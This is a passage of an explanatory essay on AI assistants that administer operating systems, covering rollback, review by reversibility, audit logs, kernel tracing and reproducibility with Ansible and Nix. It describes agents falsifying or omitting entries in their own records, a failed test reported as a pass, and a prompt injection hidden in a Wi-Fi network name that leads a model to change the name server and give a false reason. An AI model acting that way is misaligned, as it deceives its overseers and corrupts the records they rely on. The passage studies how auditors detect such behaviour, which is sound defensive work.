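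Letting the model improvise the compensation is riskier. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, the agent system SagaLLM relies on a model to find the inputs for its compensating tool calls, and the model can get them wrong. Even a correct reversal can do damage if it comes too late. When Waghmare and Sufi undid the creation of a database table by deleting the table, they also deleted a row that someone had added in the meantime. A compensating action is itself a change, so Zhang requires separate permission for it in Agent libOS.

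Software can avoid some of these repairs by delaying outgoing actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox until the system has checked the whole task, so an email still in the outbox needs no compensation. This wouldn't work for step 6, because the assistant needs the company's reply before it can carry out step 7.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

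### Saving human review for what nobody can undo

If software can reverse most local changes, people could focus on the ones it can't. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built at Amazon around this idea. The system decides whether a tool call needs review based on what the tool can do. Its file tools save a file's old contents before writing, so they need no review. Shell commands need review because the system has no general way to reverse them. A second model reviews the command, the agent can defend it, and a human decides only if the two models still disagree.

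L3M doesn't follow the principle strictly. The actions it exempts from review, which Eisenach and colleagues call "tame", also include publishing code and fetching web pages. Nobody can undo these, but they can reach only destinations that a person has approved in advance. If the owner had approved the backup company's address, a tool restricted to that address could carry out step 6 without review, even though the old key would be gone for good.

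Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. L3M solved 27.0% of them with only tame tools and 41.7% with an unreviewed shell, so it solved about a third fewer without the shell. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%, although the researchers had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

Reviewing the shell commands barely changed the success rate but required about 85% more model calls. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands, which would have gone to a human. Shell commands made up a quarter of all tool calls, so a person would have had to decide on about six of every thousand tool calls.

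Waghmare and Sufi got a less encouraging result when they tested reversibility without a reviewing model. Using records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, they counted how many approval requests different rules would have produced. A rule based mainly on whether software could restore the earlier state would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on reading and writing. L3M's low figure is therefore probably due in good part to its second model and to the destinations people approved in advance.

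It also counts only disagreements. If the assistant used the shell to delete the scanned receipts and both models mistook the folder for an old index, no human would see the command, and L3M's file tools would not have saved a copy.

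## Auditability: establishing what was done and by whom

Before anyone can undo a change, or decide whether to trust the assistant again, they have to find out what it did. An assistant's work is auditable if the record of it passes four tests:

- *Completeness*: the record includes every relevant action.
- *Attribution*: it shows who acted, and separates the assistant's actions from the user's.
- *Integrity*: nobody can alter it unnoticed.
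- *Explanation*: a reader can find the reason for each action.

It is difficult to prove that a log is complete because a missing entry looks the same as an action that never happened. Zhao (2026) shows in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this makes a claim about an agent easier to disprove than to support. If someone claims that an assistant changed only the Wi-Fi settings, one reliable entry for another change disproves the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no change went unrecorded.

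### One script, four records

Suppose the assistant repairs the Wi-Fi by running this script with administrator rights:

```
cp -r /etc/NetworkManager/conf.d /root/nm-backup
sed -i 's/3/2/' /etc/NetworkManager/conf.d/*.conf
systemctl restart NetworkManager
```

The script starts three programs, which back up a folder, edit the configuration files in it and restart the network service. Like the newcomer's 80-line script, it edits too many files, including one with the address of the server that looks up website names. The laptop can no longer open websites, and a colleague has to find out why. Four kinds of record might help:

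| Record | Complete? | Shows who acted? | Safe from alteration? | Gives the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | Shows the script, but not which files it changed | Yes, if the client labels messages and tool calls | Not if it is an ordinary file in the user's home folder | Contains the request and the model's explanation |
| Tool-call log | Shows one call, with the script's text if the tool logs it | Shows that the assistant made the call | Depends on where the log is | Only in the model's description of the script |
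| Shell history | May contain nothing | Only the account | No | No |
| Operating-system tracing | Shows the programs and files that the tracer covers | The account, and which program started which | From ordinary accounts, but not from root | No |

The shell history is the least useful record. Bash, the usual Linux shell, saves the commands a person types, but by default it saves none from scripts or from shells that another program starts. If the user had started the script by hand, the history would contain only the command that started it.

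Tracing would lead the colleague to the damaged file fastest, because it would show `sed` replacing the file. It wouldn't normally show the old address or that the user had asked only for a Wi-Fi repair. The old address is in the backup, and the request is in the transcript. The colleague would have to match the trace, backup and transcript by their times.

### How tracing follows a script

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Agent-Warden*. An agent ran a prepared script that wrote a configuration file and started another program to rename it. Later, a monitoring script that the agent had not started read the renamed file. Langfuse, a product that logs what an agent's application reports, recorded the events inside the application but could not connect the later reading to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs.

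It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and then spreads the mark by four rules:

1. A program that a marked program starts inherits the mark.
2. A file gets the mark when a marked program writes to it, and keeps it if someone renames the file.
3. A program gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
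4. When a marked program ends, the program that started it gets the mark.

In the Wi-Fi repair, the system's service supervisor restarts NetworkManager, so NetworkManager isn't a descendant of the agent's process. The third rule would still connect them, because NetworkManager reads the files that `sed` edited. The fourth rule can overstate a connection, since a program doesn't always use the results of the programs it starts.

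Agent-Warden's tracing slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%, which most users would not notice. But it doesn't yet trace network connections, and it misses some ways of reaching a file, such as mapping it into memory. It also has no access to the prompt, so it can't show why the agent acted.

### What software can log

The best argument for agents in terms of auditability is that their software can log every tool call as it happens, with its time and result, along with the conversation that led to it. A hurried administrator may type twenty commands during a fault without writing down the reasons for any of them.

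Red Hat's linux-mcp-server shows how much of this comes at no effort to the user. According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Debug Logging and Diagnostics*, the server writes one log for people and another in JSON, a format that programs can search easily. For a request to read the system log, the human-readable version would contain lines like these, shortened here:

```
2026-12-01 15:30:45.123 | TOOL_CALL: get_journal_logs | lines=200, priority=err
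2026-12-01 15:30:45.456 | TOOL_COMPLETE: get_journal_logs | status=success | duration=0.333s
```

At the normal logging level, the server also logs each command it runs on a remote machine, with the exit code. It logs local commands only at the more detailed debug level. RHEL Lightspeed's *Audit*, which documents the logging code, shows that the log omits the tool's output. The code can also hide parameters whose names suggest a secret, but it checks only the names, so a password inside a script could end up in the log.

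RHEL Lightspeed describes the log as a complete record of all operations. This is fair for the fixed tools, each of which does one known thing, but less accurate for scripts, because a log of tool calls doesn't list the files a script changes. The log would also record the faulty Wi-Fi script as a success.

Agents can also fail to record their own tool calls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records were missing replies but still looked complete.

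Heavy use can also leave gaps in a log. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that about 10% of entries disappeared without warning when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and about 31% when eight did.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for certain products. An ordinary desktop assistant probably won't count as high-risk. Zhao also points out that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question.

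### Actions under the user's name

An operating system attributes each action to an account, and an assistant often uses a person's account. If linux-mcp-server connects through the user's account, the target machine's records show the same name whether the user or the assistant ran a command.

In Zhao's example, a company's mail gateway shows that an agent's account sent four emails with attachments, but the agent's log lists only three. A person could have used the same account, so the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth. A separate account for the agent, used by nobody else, would have narrowed the possibilities considerably.

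Approvals have a similar weakness. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The chat record showed only a click under that user's account. For the Wi-Fi script, a useful approval record would include the exact text that the user approved, and the agent would be unable to write the record.

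Windows has made more progress on attribution than on protecting the log. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions runs under a separate agent account so that its work can be distinguished from the user's. Microsoft's guide to the preview also states as a principle that Windows "should" be able to verify an agent's actions with a tamper-evident log, in which any alteration would show.

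| Feature | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate account in the agent workspace | In preview since late 2025, and off by default |
| Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) | Generally available since October |
| Company identities that separate local agents from users | Promised "soon" in October, with related controls announced in November |
| Company control of local agents through Intune | In preview |
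| Tamper-evident log of agents' actions | A stated principle since 2025, but its release is unclear |

In Microsoft's MXC, only session isolation gives the agent its own identity. With process isolation, the agent's edits probably still appear under the user's name.

The company identities come from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Entra would soon help distinguish agents from users on Windows. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced controls that can restrict a risky agent without restricting the employee who uses it. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) lists the Intune part as a preview. All of this is aimed at companies, and home users get little of it.

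### A log the agent can change

By default, linux-mcp-server keeps its logs as ordinary files in the home folder of the account that runs it. If the assistant is repairing the computer that stores these logs, a script running under the same account could edit or delete them. The logs are safer when the assistant repairs another machine over SSH, because the script runs on that machine and the logs stay on the first one.

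A *hash chain* can reveal later edits. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from some data, and it changes if the data changes. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry stores its own hash and the previous entry's:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1), n, contents(n) )
```

If someone edits entry 42 of a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 43. But someone with enough rights can rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash. To expose that, an administrator has to keep a copy of the latest hash outside the agent's reach. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), an older method by Schneier and Kelsey can detect changes to entries written before an attacker took over the machine, but it can't make that machine's later entries trustworthy.

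A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues gave the coding agent aider a hash chain and made it falsify its record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed its check every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

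An auditor therefore needs a second record, written by software that the agent doesn't control. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They built a separate tool to record messages between the agent's software and the model, as well as programs and file changes on the machine. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

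In the hardest case, software reported a failed test as a pass to both the model and the record, so the messages agreed with the record. The recorder still caught all 11 false reports because it had separately saved the test program's exit code.

Kernel tracing can serve as the second record for an operating-system assistant. But the Wi-Fi script runs as root, and root can stop a tracer or delete its files, so the machine should send the entries to another computer as it produces them. In the design Jing studies, software appends every decision and action to a ledger outside the agent's reach, and a separate auditor reviews the ledger.

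### Too many entries to read

A log is useful only if someone can find the important entry. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) estimates that one agent can produce dozens of records within seconds, and that a company may run hundreds of agents at once. Its proposed system uses cheap fixed rules to select suspicious actions, and a language model examines only those. This saves money, but actions that the rules don't select aren't examined further.

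Even careful readers can miss alterations in a short record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, all from runs of seven minutes or less. Panels of three people detected 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered records. One model detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

The size of the trace matters less after a fault, when the reader knows what to look for. The colleague with the broken laptop can search the trace for the damaged file and ignore thousands of other entries. Continuous monitoring is harder because nobody knows in advance which file will matter.

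### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A model produces both a command and its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what led to the command. If the name of a nearby wireless network contained an instruction to change the laptop's name server, the model might obey it and describe the command as a Wi-Fi repair. The log would then record a false reason, even if it were complete and unaltered.

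Dai and colleagues note that an entry in their second record proves that the model produced certain words, but not that the words are true. Models that read such records often failed to make this distinction. The share of their evidence that they described as supported by something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that had such support.

Red Hat's gatekeeper doesn't solve this problem. In an example description from RHEL Lightspeed, a script changes a web server file's permissions to fix startup errors. The gatekeeper can confirm the change from the script, but not the reason for it.

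The text the model read before it acted is usually better evidence than its explanation. An investigator could also run the model again several times without the suspicious network name. If it stopped changing the name server, the network name was probably a cause. This requires the full text the model received, including the results of its tool calls. linux-mcp-server's log omits those results, so the client has to save them.

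### Why reading needs a record too

An administrator can sometimes work out what an assistant changed by comparing the disk with a backup. That doesn't work for disclosure, because leaking a file doesn't change it. If a read-only assistant has opened a file of passwords, a record of what it read may be the only way to find out which passwords to replace.

linux-mcp-server logs its read-only tools for this reason among others, and its entries would show which file the assistant opened. They wouldn't show where the contents went next. A hosted model's provider would have received them, and an attack like EchoLeak could have sent them further, so an investigator would also need the client's transcript and a record of network connections.

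Saving everything the assistant read would make the investigation easier but create another copy of the private data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, lists privacy-preserving audit systems among the field's unsolved problems. The system in *aiAuthZ* partly addresses this problem. It encrypts the contents of each entry and erases them after a set period, but keeps the decision and a hash of the contents. An auditor can still check that the chain is intact after the contents are erased.

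## Reproducibility: getting the same machine twice

Even a perfect log of an assistant's work on one server doesn't guarantee that anyone can bring a second server to the same state. That depends on three questions, which can have different answers:

- Does the same request lead the assistant to the same commands?
- Do the same commands produce the same state?
- Can someone rebuild that state from a written description?

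A company that can rebuild its servers from a description has little need for an assistant that repeats itself exactly.

### Why the same request can give different commands

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a probability, and software picks one partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output.

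In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The order slightly changes how the results are rounded, which can decide between two tokens that are almost equally probable. All the later text builds on that choice, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

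The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the better version of it took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26 with the old code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running models, adopted the same approach.

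This remedy guarantees the same output only for the same input on the same hardware and software. An operating-system assistant rarely gets the same input twice, because the logs it reads contain new timestamps and events. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the last repair. In Guillemot's case, the software changed models twice within one session.

Agents add further variation because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The temperature was 1.0, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools called scored 0.87 across runs, and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. For vague requests, the argument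 score fell to 0.52.

The runs with more consistent tool sequences succeeded more often (90.2% versus 61.2%), while differences in arguments had no clear link to failure. The second result offers little reassurance about an assistant with a shell, because its tool call is always "run this command" and the command itself is the argument. Two runs could have identical tool sequences even if one edits a file and the other deletes it.

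Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with five runs per task, at temperature zero where the vendor allowed it. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their score for consistent outcomes is:

```
(2p - 1)^2
```

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low for every model, and overall reliability had improved only a little over 24 months of releases. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, which can matter a great deal in a repair. For example, restarting NetworkManager before editing its configuration file leaves the old setting in effect. Many models were also sensitive to rewording, so two colleagues who describe the same fault differently may get different repairs. The newest models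 tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

### Commands that are safe to repeat

Rerunning saved commands avoids variation in the model's output, but the result still depends on the machine. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Idempotence matters when a connection drops and nobody knows whether a script finished, or when an administrator runs a repair on 50 servers, some of which already have it.

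The Wi-Fi repair is safe to repeat in its original form, but not in the version from the newcomer's long script:

```
sed -i 's/3/2/' /etc/NetworkManager/conf.d/default-wifi-powersave-on.conf
sed -i 's/3/2/' /etc/NetworkManager/conf.d/*.conf
```

The power-saving file contains a single 3, so running the first command again changes nothing. But suppose another file in the folder contains the address 10.0.3.53. The second command changes the first 3 on each line, so it turns the address into 10.0.2.53, and running it again turns that into 10.0.2.52.

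Commands that set a value are generally safer to repeat than commands that adjust one. In the inode case, the model's command set the limit to 35%, so repeating it would have changed nothing. Repeating Smith's request for five more percentage points would have raised the limit again, to 40%.

Some commands reach the same final state every time but cause trouble on the way. *NetAgentBench* (2026) describes two such commands on a router. The first stops the router from exchanging messages with its neighbours on all its connections, and the second allows these messages again on the connection it needs. This does no harm on a new router, but on a working one the gap between the two commands can briefly break the link.

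Idempotent commands can still produce machines that don't match. `dnf install nginx`, which installs a web server on Fedora, is safe to repeat, but it installs whichever version Fedora offers that day. A server built in March and one built in June may therefore run different versions.

### Describing the state instead of the steps

A declarative tool starts from a description of the result. In Ansible, a widely used automation tool, the description is a text file called a *playbook*. The Wi-Fi repair could look like this:

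```
- name: Turn off Wi-Fi power saving
  ansible.builtin.copy:
    dest: /etc/NetworkManager/conf.d/default-wifi-powersave-on.conf
    content: |
      [connection]
      wifi.powersave = 2
  notify: Restart NetworkManager
```

Ansible compares the file on the machine with this text. If they differ, it replaces the file and triggers the restart, which the playbook defines elsewhere; otherwise it does nothing. *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks* (Hassan, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison *state reconciliation*. It makes most Ansible tasks safe to repeat, but a playbook can also contain ordinary shell commands, which may not be.

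A playbook governs only what it mentions. In NixOS, a version of Linux, one configuration file can specify the packages, services, user accounts and network settings of the whole system, according to *NICE* (2026). Its package manager, Nix, also fixes the versions. Nix blocks network access while it builds a package, except for downloads whose fingerprint the package's author has recorded in advance (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, *Vibenix*, 2026), so a new version can't enter the build unnoticed.

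Even so, the copies aren't always exact. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that more than 99% of Nix packages could be rebuilt, but that about 9.4% had some bits that differed. *Nix* (2026), a paper about the project, uses the word "repeatable" for this reason. The differing bits matter to someone checking a package for tampering, but seldom to someone who just wants a second working server.

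In image-based systems, the developers build the core of the operating system once, and every machine receives the same image. On Bluefin, one command and a restart restore the previous version of the system. But `/etc` and `/var` remain writable, and the Wi-Fi setting is in `/etc`. An assistant could change that setting, and the change would stay on that laptop without becoming part of the image.

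### One fault, two repairs

Unrecorded changes make identical machines diverge, which administrators call *configuration drift*. Suppose a company runs a web shop on two servers, A and B, built from one playbook that installs the shop's software and its configuration file. One night the shop's logs fill both disks, and an assistant with write access repairs each server in a separate session.

On A, it edits the configuration file so that the shop logs only errors. On B, it adds a daily job that deletes logs more than a week old. Both servers recover, and nobody updates the playbook.

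| Later event | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone investigates a fraud from last month | The logs exist but contain only errors | The logs are gone |
| Ansible runs the playbook again | It restores the old configuration file, so the disk starts to fill again | It leaves the daily job alone, because the playbook doesn't mention it |
| The company rebuilds both servers | The repair is gone | The repair is gone |

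The case in the second row is the most confusing for whoever is on duty. The same playbook runs on two supposedly identical servers, and weeks later only one fails. Rebuilding them makes them identical again but brings the fault back on both.

A log of the assistant's commands would help explain all this, but it is a poor substitute for a playbook because it would include failed attempts and commands that made sense only in the state the server was in that night.

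### Letting the assistant write the description

The common compromise is for the assistant to write the description, a person to review it, and a deterministic tool to apply it. Red Hat recommends a version of this for its own assistant. It built linux-mcp-server to investigate faults on one machine, and treats changing a whole company's machines as a separate task. Once an administrator has found the cause and shown that a local fix works, Red Hat says the infrastructure team should agree on a lasting solution with the application's owner. The team can then write that solution into Ansible, which Red Hat describes as "deterministic automation".

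For the web shop, the work might go like this:

1. The assistant finds the cause on server A, and an administrator tries a temporary fix there.
2. The team and the shop's owner decide to keep full logs for 30 days.
3. The assistant adds a task to the playbook that deletes older ones.
4. A person reads the change. Ansible's check mode then lists what it would alter, without altering it.
5. Ansible applies the playbook to one server and, if that works, to the other.

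The assistant might have written step 3 differently on another day, but this no longer matters because the team keeps one version and Ansible uses it every time. The assistant also needs far less access, since it can edit the playbook on a separate machine and have only read access to the servers.

The compromise has its own risk because Ansible will apply a mistake in the playbook as consistently as a correct line. The trial on a single server is important because a bad playbook can damage every server, whereas a bad command typed on server A damages only that one.

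### How well models write configuration

The compromise is useful only if models can write descriptions that work. Hassan and colleagues ran playbooks that 14 small open models wrote for 126 tasks. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 changes to programs that generate descriptions of cloud systems. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) covers seven models writing for Terraform, a declarative tool for cloud systems. Monis and colleagues had their agent, Vibenix, write build instructions for Nix packages. The table gives a leading result from each.

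| Evaluation and model | What counted as success | One attempt | With retries or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | The machine reached the desired state | 3.5% | 12.0% within ten attempts |
| Tarasova and colleagues: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The code passed every test | 34% | 64% after one round of error messages |
| Vargas and colleagues: Claude Opus 4 | Terraform accepted the file and could plan the changes | 71% | Not reported |
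| Monis and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5 | The package built | 5.6%, using a different tool | 95.3% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show steady progress from 3.5% to 95.3%. All the models were small or have since been surpassed, and current ones would probably do better.

Feedback from a deterministic tool made a large difference. Vibenix runs Nix, gives any error to the model and tries again, and almost all its successes came within five rounds. The tool with the 5.6% success rate makes only one attempt, but it also lacks other features. Vibenix still built 85.8% of a sample of 267 packages with nearly all its optional features off, so the feedback loop probably accounts for most of the gain. Vibenix also updated existing packages successfully in 87.6% of cases. In the cloud tests, some error messages revealed the expected values, so the improvement from feedback may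 be exaggerated.

A description that a tool accepts can still be wrong. When Monis and colleagues checked 100 of the packages by hand, 47% worked properly. After the model ran each package in a virtual machine and corrected the problems it found, 82% did, but this roughly doubled the cost, to $0.33 per package. Hassan and colleagues show a playbook that compares a version number stored as text with the number 7. The comparison never succeeds, so Ansible skips the step. A trial run would reveal this error, which a reviewer could easily miss.

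Security was worse. Even with detailed security instructions, only 23.1% of Claude Opus 4's valid Terraform files and 1.4% of GPT-5.4's passed every check by Checkov, a program that looks for unsafe settings. Vargas and colleagues point out that configuration written by people often fails such checks too, and recommend running the scanners on everything a model writes.

### People typing commands

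Defenders of write access can rightly reply that a person typing commands is no more reproducible than a model. Two administrators responding to the same fault could easily have made the two different repairs to the web shop, and might not have recorded them. A read-only assistant doesn't change this, since a person who follows its advice by hand also leaves the playbook out of date. The objection therefore applies to any unrecorded change, whether a person or a model makes it.

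An assistant could worsen drift by speeding up repairs so much that people make more of them. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh also won't remember an odd fix from last spring, as a colleague might. But it can draft the playbook change as soon as the repair works, a chore that tired administrators tend to skip.

Reproducibility matters most to people who run many similar machines or must be able to replace one quickly, and much less to someone with one personal laptop. That owner has no second machine to match, and learning Nix to preserve a single Wi-Fi setting would take far longer than making the change again. They need a backup of their files and perhaps a short note of what the assistant changed. They may not want the same settings on their next laptop. If its Wi-Fi card wakes from sleep properly, turning off power saving would only drain the battery faster.
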